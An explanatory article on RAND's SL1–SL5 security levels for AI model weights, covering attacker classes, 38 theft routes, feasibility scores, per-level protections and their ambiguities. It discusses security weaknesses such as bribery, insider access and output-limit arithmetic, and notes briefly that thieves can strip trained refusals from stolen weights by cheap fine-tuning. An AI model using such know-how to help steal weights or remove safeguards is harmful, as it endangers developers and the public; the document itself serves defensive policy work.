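# RAND's Security Levels for AI Model Weights and Their Use as a Common Standard

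## Why AI developers needed a common measure of weight security

RAND's security levels are five grades of protection, SL1 to SL5, for the weights of advanced AI models. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer. RAND, a non-profit research organisation in the United States, proposed the levels in May 2024. Each level is defined by the attackers it would likely stop from stealing the weights, from amateurs at SL1 to the top-priority operations of the most capable states at SL5. RAND also suggested a list of minimum protections for each level. Several AI developers' safety policies have since cited the levels, and so have policy proposals. But RAND did not write them as a formal standard, and two people who cite the same level may mean different things by it.

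### What a thief gets

A developer trains a large language model by running enormous amounts of text through a network and repeatedly adjusting the network's internal numbers to improve its predictions. The result is a set of files, which run to terabytes for a frontier model (one that matches or exceeds the best of its time). *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) uses "weights" for everything the model learns this way, including the numbers engineers call biases.

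Model weights cost far more to produce than to use. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and a rumour that GPT-4's training data exceeded ten terabytes. Running a finished model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is about three-quarters of a word). At that price, $78 million would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens. Some of these figures were outsiders' guesses and all are now old, but the gap is wide enough that the comparison would hold even if they were off by a factor of ten.

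Besides the weights, a thief needs the model's architecture (the structure it had before training) and computers to run it on. The thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the RAND report's lead author said a thief would also need some machine-learning skill, but called all of this "fairly small potatoes" compared with producing the weights.

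A developer's safeguards stop working once a model is stolen. A company that sells access to a model on its own servers can monitor what customers ask and cut them off, but it can't do this when a copy runs on someone else's machines. Companies also train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a thief can undo that with a little more training. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), Anthropic disregarded trained refusals when judging how dangerous a model would be in the wrong hands, because an attacker could almost certainly remove them for less than 1 per cent of the original training cost.

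Rodriguez asked Nevo whether stolen weights lose their value once the next generation of models arrives. Nevo thought this depended on the thief's purpose. The weights lose value over time for a state that wants to catch up economically, although the theft might still put it years ahead of where it would have been. Someone who wants to use the model for a terrible act loses nothing when the company releases a better one. The second argument seems right to me, but it weakens once anyone can lawfully download an equally capable model.

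 RAND left openly released models out of its scope for a related reason: once the public has the weights, guarding particular copies achieves nothing.

### Why weights and not code, data or architecture

AI companies have other secrets worth stealing, but RAND focused on model weights, partly because much of the cost of developing a model goes into producing them and partly because a company has a realistic chance of protecting them.

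A model's architecture is little enough information for an engineer to memorize, and many engineers and researchers need to know it to do their jobs. Training data often comes from public websites or commercial suppliers, so other people already have much of it. RAND acknowledged that source code also matters, but left the question of how to protect it to others.

Weights are easier to guard on both counts. Moving terabytes takes time and shows up in network traffic. Staff use the weights constantly, but few of them need to read the numbers themselves. Researchers can send questions to a model through software that returns its answers without giving them the file.

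Nevo used arithmetic to show why the number of people with read access to the weights matters. Suppose a chief executive has 50 employees with full read access and is 98 per cent sure that each one will stay honest. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all 50 stay honest is 0.98^50, or about 36 per cent, so the chance that somebody leaks the weights is nearly two in three. Nevo doubted that any chief executive could be that sure of 50 people.

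RAND assumes that customers expect a commercial model to be available online at all hours, so its developer cannot simply lock the weights in a room with no network connection.

Security levels for weights do not cover the theft of techniques and design know-how, which RAND researchers examined two years later in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). They agreed that a thief can use stolen weights at once. A stolen technique, however, can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, if the thief has the computers, data and engineers to apply it. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival who had learned this method before its publication would have had an advantage in every later model. Such know-how can leak in a conversation, so the researchers gave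 it a separate set of five levels. They suggest that a company might reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its techniques. A claim to meet SL4 therefore covers only the weights, and is little evidence of how well the company protects its other secrets.

### Two early leaks

RAND could point to one leading model that had already leaked beyond recall, and arguably to a second.

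In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA language models, in four sizes of up to 65 billion parameters, to researchers it approved case by case. Early in March someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and copies spread quickly through file-sharing networks. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* quotes a Meta spokesperson who conceded that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but defended the release strategy.

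The other case involved the French company Mistral. Around 28 January 2024, a user named "Miqu Dev" uploaded an unfamiliar model to HuggingFace, a site where developers share models, and people soon noticed that it came close to GPT-4 on one test. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, said an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of an old Mistral model. Mensch does not seem to have been very upset, since VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reports a comment under the upload, apparently from him, suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution".

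Neither account describes a break-in at the developer. Meta and Mistral had both given outsiders access to the weights, and Mistral's leak came from one of those outsiders. The cases are therefore poor evidence of how a developer's defences would hold against a skilled thief, but better evidence that developers cannot recall leaked weights and that every additional holder is a risk. OpenAI had been more cautious. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes OpenAI's October 2023 statement that it shared the weights of its unreleased and proprietary models only with Microsoft. The public could not tell from this how hard those weights would be to steal.

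### What the first safety frameworks left unclear

In a safety framework, a developer describes the dangerous abilities it will test its models for and the safeguards it will add if it finds them. A capability threshold is the point at which a model's abilities call for stronger safeguards. A typical threshold is the ability to give a novice real help in making a biological weapon. Security belongs in a safety framework because a model that has crossed a threshold is dangerous if stolen, even if the developer never releases it.

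METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023. Anthropic published the first one that September, and OpenAI followed in December. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published frameworks, eleven of which included measures to secure model weights. A California transparency law, which Anthropic endorsed, made publication mandatory in the state from 1 January 2026.

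The 2023 frameworks tied security to risk, but an outsider comparing them would have struggled to tell how much security either company was promising. Anthropic at least specified the types of attacker. It promised to harden security against opportunists for its existing models. For the next, more dangerous class, it promised that non-state attackers would be "unlikely" to steal the weights and that states could not do so "without significant expense", but it did not quantify either phrase. An appendix listed protections, including decoy systems to expose intruders and limits on how many queries one set of credentials could make, but many entries were as vague as the instruction to harden hardware against external attack.

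OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* was vaguer about security. If a model reached "high" risk, OpenAI would harden its controls against theft, "as assessed and implemented by the Security team", so the same team would choose the measures and judge whether they were good enough. The commitment named no class of attacker and gave a short list of steps that hardening "might require", one of which was to give information security a higher priority. OpenAI did promise independent audits of its risk evaluations and the matching safeguards, but the framework gave auditors almost no security requirement to check against.

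A company that misjudges its own security normally bears most of the loss. But if its stolen model weights could help someone kill large numbers of people, its security team's misjudgment of the threat could also endanger the public. RAND therefore saw a need for outsiders to understand "how an organization's security measures translate into actual security".

Existing cybersecurity guidance did not give AI developers a shared understanding of weight security. RAND observed that general frameworks, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had moved away from fixed levels and left each organisation to set its own requirements. This suits organisations that differ widely, but two of them can follow the same guidance and still disagree widely about what counts as secure. Narrower standards, such as the ISA/IEC 62443 series for industrial control systems,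 are more concrete, but people may concentrate on the listed requirements and neglect the particular dangers they face. RAND designed its levels to be closer to these concrete standards than to the general frameworks.

The difficulty persists in later frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) describes the leading companies' updated frameworks as fuller but with "weak teeth", because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds and genuinely independent audits.

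### The RAND project

In 2023, RAND published an interim report by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav, Ajay Karpur, Jeff Alstott and Jason Matheny that described about 40 ways to steal weights. The final report described 38 and set out the five levels. RAND's *One Way to Make AI More Secure* (2024) announced it to newsletter readers on 30 May. The final report added Yogev Bar-On and Henry Bradley as authors and no longer listed Matheny. All of its authors worked at RAND except Lahav, who came from the security company Pattern Labs, now Irregular. Gifts from RAND supporters, whom the funding note does not name, paid for the work.

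Anthropic developed the first safety framework while RAND's project was still under way. It consulted the RAND team on its 2023 security commitments and based its lists of protections on the team's unpublished report. The resemblance between Anthropic's early wording and RAND's levels is therefore not evidence that the two groups arrived at the same scheme independently.

### What makes a document a working standard

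A shared vocabulary needs only rough agreement about words. A technical standard that outsiders can rely on has to pass five tests:

1. It has one agreed meaning. Everyone who cites a given level is referring to the same thing.
2. Its requirements are testable. Two competent assessors who examine the same system should reach the same verdict.
3. A body maintains it, which means that somebody has the authority to correct the text, settle disputes about it and publish new versions.
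4. It has a conformity assessment, a procedure by which someone establishes that a product or organisation meets the requirements.
5. Failure has consequences, such as a lost contract, a fine or a ban on release.

FIPS 140-3, a US government standard that RAND mentioned as one of the more concrete ones, passes all five. It defines four security levels for cryptographic modules, the hardware and software that encrypt data. NIST maintains the standard, accredited laboratories test the modules, and federal agencies may use only validated modules to protect sensitive information.

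Weight security is harder to treat this way. A laboratory can test a cryptographic module on its own, whereas the protection of weights depends on a company's staff, buildings and suppliers, and on attackers who keep learning. RAND acknowledged that judging which real systems conform is "a challenging and even controversial task". The agreed meaning is also less simple than it looks, because RAND gave every level both a security goal and a list of measures. A company could implement every listed measure and still lose its weights to the attacker that the level is meant to stop, or it could stop that attacker with different defences. RAND called its lists "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", expected them to need correction, and offered them to security teams to inform their own decisions.

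## How RAND derived the levels from attackers and attack routes

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) derived RAND's levels in four steps. They defined five classes of attacker, listed the routes by which someone could steal weights, estimated each class's chance of success on each route, and used those estimates to decide which protections belong at each level.

Much of the material came from interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. Six were information security specialists from government national security, six were prominent security industry experts, four were independent AI experts who had previously worked at frontier AI organisations, and two specialised in insider threats. Eighteen therefore worked, or had worked, for the kind of company whose security the levels describe. They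 knew how engineers use weights from day to day, which an outsider could easily get wrong, but strict requirements would also apply to their current or former employers. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that the national security experts came from several countries and that the team heard from people who work on both attack and defence.

### Five classes of attacker

RAND calls its attacker classes operational capacities, OC1 to OC5. They classify operations rather than organisations, because a state that can mount a very large operation will not do so for every target. Each definition sets rough limits on an operation's people, time and money.

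| Class | People | Time | Budget | What they start with | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access to the organisation | Hobbyist hackers; experienced hackers making untargeted mass attacks |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One person broadly capable in security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal cyber infrastructure, no access | Individual professional hackers; capable groups' low-priority attacks |
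| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with much less expertise | Several months | Up to $1 million; far less for an insider | Major attack infrastructure but no access; for an insider, significant access | Famous criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people experienced in cybersecurity, human intelligence, physical operations and other fields | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, the ability to intercept communications | Leading state-sponsored groups, many foreign intelligence agencies |
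| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | OC4's state resources, plus infrastructure and access built up over decades | The handful of operations that the most capable states care about most |

The names are only illustrations, and where a name conflicts with the definition, the definition applies. One country can appear in both of the top classes, OC4 and OC5. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, and Nevo compared OC4 to a country's army and OC5 to its special forces. Each class has all the capacities of the classes below it, so a system at SL4 must also withstand criminals and insiders.

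OC3 is the least tidy class because it includes both insiders and criminal gangs. A researcher who decides to steal a model may know little about hacking but starts with access that a gang would need months to gain. RAND put them together because defending against either costs about the same. Nevo added that many of the same defences work against both, since both can get past the first line of defence. The insider is already behind it, and the gang may have a zero-day, a software flaw not yet known to the vendor or the wider security community. However, a company that keeps criminals out but could easily lose its weights to an employee falls short of SL3, and the scale has no label for this partial protection.

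The steps between classes are also uneven. The budget ceiling rises tenfold from OC1 to OC2, a hundredfold to OC3, tenfold to OC4 and a hundredfold to OC5. RAND describes the classes as thresholds on a continuum, and some real operations will fall between them. A $100 million operation is too large for OC4, so a company that has reached SL4 has not claimed it can withstand one. The dollar figures also make defenses look stronger than they are, because they include only what an attacker spends on the particular operation. A state that has already paid for its tools can reuse them at little extra cost.

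These definitions have been stable so far. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted them unchanged in 2026, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the most capable attacker in nearly the same words.

### Thirty-eight routes in nine categories

RAND next listed 38 ways to get at the weights, which it calls attack vectors.

| Category | Routes | What the attacker does |
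|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Uses software flaws to make a machine obey |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Obtains or misuses someone's legitimate login |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Defeats the system that decides who gets in |
| Bypassing the primary security system | 3 | Finds a less protected way to the same data |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Exploits machine-learning software or the model's own answers |
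| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Reaches isolated systems or picks up signals that leak from them |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Gets to the equipment in person, by stealth or force |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Goes through a supplier's products, code or staff |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Recruits, pressures or plants people |

RAND generally included an attack route only if there was evidence that someone had used it successfully against a real digital system. It also included routes that most of the experts who commented on them thought were new but likely, such as several of the AI-specific attacks, and routes that more than one expert said attackers had used, although the evidence was not public. RAND left out attacks unlikely to help a thief reach the weights, such as corrupting a model's training data.

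A real theft usually combines several attack routes. Nevo's example of a supply chain attack was the SolarWinds hack, which began in 2019. Investigators attribute it to a group sponsored by Russia's foreign intelligence service. The attackers tampered with the updates of a widely used software product, gaining hidden access to 18,000 organisations. They then focused on more than 200 of these, including Microsoft and several US government departments. They went undetected for about 14 months.

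Strength in one category does not make up for weakness in another. Nevo called security "roughly a weakest link kind of game", and RAND gave the example of a company with comprehensive defences but a forgotten, poorly protected copy of the weights. An assessor therefore cannot average a company's performance across the nine categories.

### What a feasibility score means

Nevo and colleagues scored each pairing of attack route and attacker class from 1 to 5, making 190 scores in all. A score of 1 means up to a 20 per cent chance of success, 2 means 20 to 40 per cent, 3 means 40 to 60 per cent, 4 means 60 to 80 per cent, and 5 means more than 80 per cent.

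The probability is for a single operation against an average technology company that has only the widely available protections of SL1. If a route consists of defeating a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, the experts assumed that the target had that defence. They also had to consider whether an attacker would be willing to use the route, given its costs and risks. The most capable states have enough soldiers for a military takeover, so it presumably scores only 2 for OC5 because few states would risk one.

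"Success" means that the attacker gets closer to the weights. Social engineering, which means deceiving staff into giving up access, scores 5 for OC3, so a criminal gang has a better than 80 per cent chance of getting closer to the weights this way, but not necessarily of stealing them. The experts assumed a victim at SL1, and RAND gave no matching probabilities for better-defended targets, so a reader can't use the scores to work out how well a company at SL3 or SL4 would hold up.

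Brass-Gershovich and colleagues came closer to this when they reused the method for techniques and design know-how. They asked 20 experts about 44 routes and had them rate the defences as well as the attacks, then compared the two to find levels that were too weak or too strong. Their scores are not directly comparable with those in the 2024 table, because their experts answered yes or no and the team converted the combined answers to a five-point scale. A middling score may therefore mean that the experts were split, whereas a 3 in the 2024 table means roughly even odds of success.

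The 2024 definition is also inconsistent about which member of an attacker class the score describes. A note to the table refers to an "arbitrary" member, while the accompanying explanation refers to the member most capable of the attack in question. The difference matters most for OC3, where the typical gang and the best-placed insider have very different chances of success.

RAND acknowledged that scores for one operation also understate the danger from repeated attempts. For example, if 100 attackers independently try a hypothetical route that works 1 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. Real attempts are not fully independent, because a defence that stops one attacker may stop the others for the same reason, and a company that notices an attack can fix the weakness.

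Repeated attacks also affect how much protection a level provides. RAND's goal for SL4 is to stop "most" OC4 operations, but it set no limit on how many a company might face. If a system stops nine in ten, the chance that at least one of ten independent operations succeeds is about 65 per cent. Two people could therefore agree that the system meets the goal but disagree about whether the weights are safe.

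### From scores to levels

The rule that connects attackers to protections is short. RAND places a protection against a given route in the lowest level whose attacker class scores above 1 on that route. Five rows from the table of scores show how it works:

| Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | Protections start at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | SL1 |
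| Finding and using a single zero-day | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | SL2 |
| Bribery | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | SL3 |
| Placing an agent among job candidates | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | SL4 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | SL5 |

Bribery, for example, scores 1 for amateurs and lone professionals, so the rule requires no protection against it at SL1 or SL2. The score rises to 4 at OC3, and protections against bribery start at SL3.

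Under this rule, ten of the 38 routes start at SL1, five at SL2, fourteen at SL3, eight at SL4 and one at SL5. All four credential routes start at SL1, while the physical routes range from SL1 to SL5. The fourteen that start at SL3 include bribery and extortion. RAND gives inconsistent counts of the routes that only states can use, with "about a dozen" in its summary and eight in its main text, but its table lists nine. The count of eight probably leaves out military takeover, the only route that starts at SL5.

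The results depend heavily on RAND's cutoff for feasibility. RAND treated a chance of up to 20 per cent as infeasible, and 28 of the 38 routes first count as feasible with a score of 2, the lowest that qualifies. With a cutoff of 40 per cent, 26 of those routes would have started at a higher level and two would have dropped out. If the experts overestimated those routes by one step, correcting the error would have the same effect. Bribery and extortion would stay at SL3 in either case, and social engineering at SL1.

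Anyone with the table can repeat this exercise and get the same starting levels, but not RAND's lists of measures, which also depend on a good deal of judgement. The rule sets the level at which a protection first appears but not how strong it should be. For example, social engineering counts from SL1 onwards, but criminals are much better at it than amateurs, so the defence has to improve as the levels rise. RAND settled such matters by consulting the experts repeatedly, and also considered how measures interact and how many independent layers of defence a system needs. It described the process as general engagement with feedback rather than "a strict formulaic process".

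### How reliable the scores are

RAND asked the experts for scores, showed them tentative results, invited corrections, and then brought them together in workshops. Because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, each published score is a "center of mass" of their opinions, which RAND distinguished from a mathematical average. The table does not show a range around each score.

Most experts commented on only a minority of the routes. RAND encouraged them to concentrate on estimates they thought were wrong, so an expert who didn't comment on an estimate may have agreed with it or may not have known whether it was right.

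RAND disregarded expert opinions that the evidence directly contradicted, such as a claim that a route was infeasible for criminals when criminals had used it several times. This is reasonable, but it mostly pushes scores upwards, because past attacks can prove that a route is possible, but a lack of them is little evidence that it isn't.

Opinions differed much less about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that defenders see tens of thousands of attacks by the two weakest classes every year, so they know what these attackers can do. They know less about OC3 but still have enough cases to learn from. He described "huge uncertainty" about the top two classes.

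Agreement among experts also varied by type of attack. They largely agreed about ordinary digital attacks but gave widely varying answers about attacks involving suppliers, physical access, human intelligence, and isolated networks or leaking signals. Seven of the nine routes that start at SL4 or SL5 belong to these disputed categories. An eighth is AI-specific, and most experts agreed only that nobody could be sure about such attacks. The scores that separate SL4 and SL5 from the lower levels are therefore the least reliable.

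The most optimistic experts told the team that standard industry practice protects a company against even the most capable states. The most pessimistic said that nothing physically possible would stop such states. Nevo thought known breaches clearly refuted the first view. He thought the second was slightly overstated, because states are known to have wanted some secrets and failed to get them. His argument does not establish that any particular set of defences would stop an OC5 operation.

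More public data would not easily settle the matter, since advanced attackers often go undetected for years. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND concluded that counting known incidents would systematically underestimate what states can do. That was a good reason to ask people with inside knowledge, although readers cannot check what those people know.

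RAND thought its scores were more likely to be too low than too high. Attackers may have methods that no defender has discovered, and new methods will appear. The analysis also assumes that any attacking state is foreign and working in secret. A company would find its weights much harder to protect from its own government if that government were willing to use its domestic powers against the company.

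RAND published the estimates anyway because developers and policymakers were already trying to match security to models' abilities, which requires some way of grading attackers. Stating the assumptions about each class of attacker lets readers who disagree adjust them. Nevo also wanted to avoid classing systems as simply secure or insecure. No system is perfectly secure, he said, but investment in security raises the resources an attacker needs. These reasons justify using the scores to plan defences. They are not enough for an assessor who has to certify that a system would stop OC4, because two competent experts could still disagree about what an OC4 attacker can do.

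The scores are also estimates of what was feasible in 2024, and AI is changing what weak attackers can do. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a set of hacking puzzles that people with no cyber expertise can now solve in under an hour, provided they can install Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The researchers thought it reasonable to assume that novices would very soon be able to exploit many unpatched systems, if they could not already. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal for the think tank Institute for Progress, Nevo likewise expected AI models to give attackers with few resources more and more power.

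OC1 still means one person with several days and $1,000. But that person can now do more, so stopping OC1 may take stronger defences than RAND listed for SL1 in 2024.

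## What each of the five levels requires

The table gives each level's security goal, quoted from RAND's definitions, and the number of new measures on its list.

| Level | Security goal | New measures listed |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | "can likely thwart amateur attempts" | 26 |
| SL2 | "can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts" | 40 |
| SL3 | "can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats" | 40 |
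| SL4 | "can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions" | 41 |
| SL5 | "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations" by the most capable states | 17 |

The lists are cumulative, so a company at SL4 also needs everything from SL1 to SL3. SL5 adds few measures because it already includes those from the lower levels. Some measures, such as the deadlines for installing software updates, replace weaker versions from lower levels.

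Some goals are firmer than others. A system at SL1 to SL4 will "likely" stop its attackers, while at SL5 it need only be plausible to claim that the system would. The goals for SL2, SL4 and SL5 include the word "most", but those for SL1 and SL3 do not. RAND does not explain this difference and may not have intended it, but read literally, SL3 is stricter about criminal gangs than SL2 is about lone professionals.

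RAND intended the levels to cover five settings: training, research, the developer's own use of the model, public access over the internet, and copies that other organisations run on their own premises. So a company has not reached SL3 if it protects its public service to that level but not its research cluster.

### How the protections build up

A company can meet much of SL1 by buying ordinary security products and renting servers from an established cloud provider, which already guards its data centres. The company also gives staff only the access they need, requires a second proof of identity at login, and checks its own systems for flaws at least once a year. RAND advises companies at this stage against building their own security tools, because doing so is more likely to introduce new flaws than to fix known ones. It considers SL1 reliable against only the most trivial attackers.

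SL2 mostly requires good industry practice, applied everywhere. Staff log in to sensitive systems with physical security keys. The security team sends them fake phishing messages to find out who needs more training, and an accredited outside firm tries to break in before the company considers the system secure. SL2's goal does not cover insiders, although RAND called them one of the biggest risks to a system at this level.

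At SL3 the company has to assume that an attacker already has some unexpected advantage, such as a zero-day or a job at the company. It therefore reduces its attack surface, the parts of its systems that an attacker can reach. It screens its staff and requires any supplier that could access sensitive material to meet the company's own security standard. An elite outside team receives substantial funding, the system's code and an employee's login, and tries to access the weights. The company also needs two independent layers of defence. RAND counts layers as independent only if each would hold even after every other layer had failed completely, and testers count the failure of one layer as a failure of the whole system.

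At SL4, RAND stops trusting software and general-purpose hardware at critical points. Staff with sensitive access use stripped-down computers such as Chromebooks and leave their phones outside. Anyone with direct access to the weights goes through a programme comparable to the one the US military uses for people who work with nuclear weapons. The company vets its investors, and its security team can veto product decisions. Popular machine-learning software would probably fail the required review because it depends on so much other code. The company would then have to put great effort into securing it or write its own.

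Much of SL5 resembles the protection of top-secret intelligence. Several armed guards watch the site at all times, nobody works on the system alone, and staff inspect the equipment about once a week for drill holes and replaced cables. Senior officials get personal protection and help from counterintelligence specialists. If someone loses a key to the weights, the data it unlocks cannot be recovered. Staff may not break a security rule to fix a fault, even if the service is down.

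Some of these requirements come with numbers:

| Requirement | SL1 | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for updates | Two weeks, or a month in difficult cases | 7 days for personal devices, 21 for production systems | 2 and 7 days for critical security updates | As SL3 | As SL3 |
| Security team | Possibly one person | Qualified staff on call at all hours | At least two dozen people or 5% of headcount, whichever is larger | About 100 people, at least ten with experience of state-level attacks | Adds a dedicated team that hunts for zero-days |
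| Independent layers of defence | None specified | None specified | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| US government rules to match | None for sensitive data | None for sensitive data | NIST SP 800-171, for contractors with sensitive unclassified data | FedRAMP High, for cloud services | Rules for top-secret compartmented intelligence |

An assessor could check most of these figures. Other entries depend much more on judgement, such as "significant investment in advanced security systems" at SL4, or the "unreasonable" power that the SL4 security team should have to resist pressure from colleagues. RAND also asked companies to match the government rules but not necessarily to obtain government certification, so a company could carry out the whole SL4 list without being officially certified.

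### Storing and using the weights

The rules for the weights themselves show most clearly how the levels differ.

| Level | Where the company keeps the weights | How people use them |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Mostly on a cloud provider's servers, with best-effort encryption | Relevant groups of staff have access, which the company logs |
| SL2 | Only on servers, with encryption keys in a management system | The full development team may have access, using physical security keys |
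| SL3 | In a few central places, on dedicated machines | Through interfaces that make copying difficult |
| SL4 | In isolated setups, with a hardware limit on outgoing data | Through special-purpose hardware |
| SL5 | On a completely isolated network or in a tamperproof device | In person, or through a device that cannot release the weights |

At SL1 the company protects the weights with at least 128-bit encryption and trusts employees to keep sensitive files on company devices and accounts. At SL2 it uses 256-bit encryption and bans copies on laptops. Researchers may copy the weights to another server, but every copy needs the same protection, and the company must either block stray copies or search for them regularly.

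Encryption does little against someone who is entitled to decrypt the file. At SL3, therefore, even authorised staff lose the ability to read the weights directly. RAND suggests three ways for them to keep working:

1. They use functions that the security team has approved, such as sending text to the model and receiving its answer. The team has to consider what repeated use would reveal. A function that returns a single weight looks harmless, but an employee could call it again and again until they had the whole model.
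2. They run any code they like on a secure server that can release only a little data, for example less than 1 per cent of the weights' size in a year.
3. They work freely in a room whose computers have no outside connections, and security staff make sure that no storage device enters or leaves.

The SL3 list also limits how many people have each kind of access. Up to 100 may use the server with limited output, 50 may use the isolated room, and 20 may copy the weights. These rules would change how researchers work, because much existing software for debugging models or studying their internals gives users full access to the weights and so fits none of the three options.

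RAND's example figures for limiting output are inconsistent. RAND suggests that each approved researcher could have a quota of 1 gigabyte a month, at which rate one researcher would need 1,000 months to remove a one-terabyte model. But it also suggests allowing perhaps 50 accounts (elsewhere, 100 people), and 50 accounts could together remove the model in 20 months. RAND also advises companies to assume that a thief needs no more than a tenth of the data, because a compressed copy or a part of the model may work well enough. Fifty accounts could remove that much in two months. The figures were only examples, but a company that copied them without doing the arithmetic could end up with much weaker protection than it expected.

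At SL4 the limit applies to every connection between the weights and the outside world, and hardware enforces it. A company might use a cable with a low maximum data rate, so that an intruder who controls all the software still can't send the weights out quickly. The example limit is 5 per cent of the weights' size per year. For a one-terabyte model, that is about 1.6 kilobytes, or roughly 400 tokens of plain text, per second, shared among everyone who uses that setup.

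A popular chatbot needs far more output than this. Its developer could run many isolated setups, but if each has its own limit, 20 of them could together release as much data in a year as the model contains. RAND said choosing the right limit would take more research. Its experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some thought they would be extremely useful and hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought they would severely harm legitimate work and still not stop a thief.

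SL4 also includes confidential computing, in which a processor protects data even while using it. The chip creates the key to the weights, never releases it, and decrypts the weights only for code that the company has audited and signed. That code can output only the model's answers. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was an important next step, but in mid-2024 the technique was not ready for routine use on AI chips, and the available versions did not protect against physical attacks.

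For SL5, RAND describes two places to keep the weights. The first is a completely isolated network, which RAND expected companies to use for training and at least some research. Several people must approve any data that leaves the network, and no more than 50 gigabytes may leave in a month. That limit allows 600 gigabytes a year, more than half of a one-terabyte model, so the protection depends more on the people who check each transfer than on the limit.

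The second is a tamperproof device that can run and fine-tune the model (train it a little further) but has no way to output the weights. Banks and certificate authorities already protect cryptographic keys with similar devices, called hardware security modules. RAND expected every model in everyday use at SL5 to run on such devices, but knew of none built for AI. It also specified that the casing conform to "Security Level 6" of FIPS 140-3, a standard with only four levels. This is presumably a slip, but nobody could certify a device against that requirement as written.

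### Why SL3 is the hardest level to interpret

SL3 has to stop both criminal gangs and insiders. The defences against them only partly overlap, so RAND included every measure needed against either threat.

Some of the 40 new measures are aimed at insiders. The company checks the background of every employee and screens those with sensitive access every six months. It tells staff that it monitors how they use the weights, and it trains them to report worrying behaviour. RAND cites a US Defense Department study in which colleagues had noticed such behaviour in almost 40 per cent of the cases that led to convictions. Other measures, such as faster updates and a strict inventory of software, do more to keep outsiders away. The restricted interfaces protect against both groups, because a hacker who has taken over an employee's computer can do whatever that employee can do.

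RAND did not label the measures by purpose, so if a company says it has carried out 35 of the 40, an outsider needs to know which five are missing. Without the staff screening and the restricted interfaces, the company may be well protected from gangs but badly exposed to its own employees. A company missing a few network controls could have the opposite problem. Neither has reached SL3, and having carried out a similar number of measures does not make them equally close to it.

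At SL3, "insider" also has a narrow meaning. It covers a disgruntled employee or one who takes a gang's bribe, but protection against an agent whom a state plants among the job candidates starts only at SL4. A company could therefore meet the SL3 goal and still lose its weights to an employee who was working for a foreign intelligence service.

The experts mostly agreed on the lists for SL1 and SL2. They disagreed about details at SL3, where some wanted slightly more security, some wanted slightly less, and others wanted to add or remove a few measures. One of the larger disputes was about how many people should have access to the weights. Some experts insisted that a company had to cut that number sharply to protect the weights, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. RAND's limits of 100, 50 and 20 look like a compromise, and RAND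 argued that better interfaces would make the choice less difficult.

### Whether a company can reach SL4 or SL5

RAND (2024) listed eight urgent steps for AI companies, including centralising the weights, reducing the number of people with access, and starting an insider threat programme. It thought companies could complete most of these steps within about a year if they prioritised them, but said that none had yet done so comprehensively. Most of the steps correspond to SL3 measures, so RAND apparently considered much of that level achievable fairly soon.

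RAND was much less optimistic about SL5, which it called "currently not possible" because ordinary products and industry practice could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Some of the measures on the SL5 list did not exist yet. RAND had left out anything that needed novel research or might prove infeasible, so it considered the remaining work mostly development and construction. It thought this might take, for example, five years, and doubted that companies would do it without outside encouragement. They would probably also need help from the national security community.

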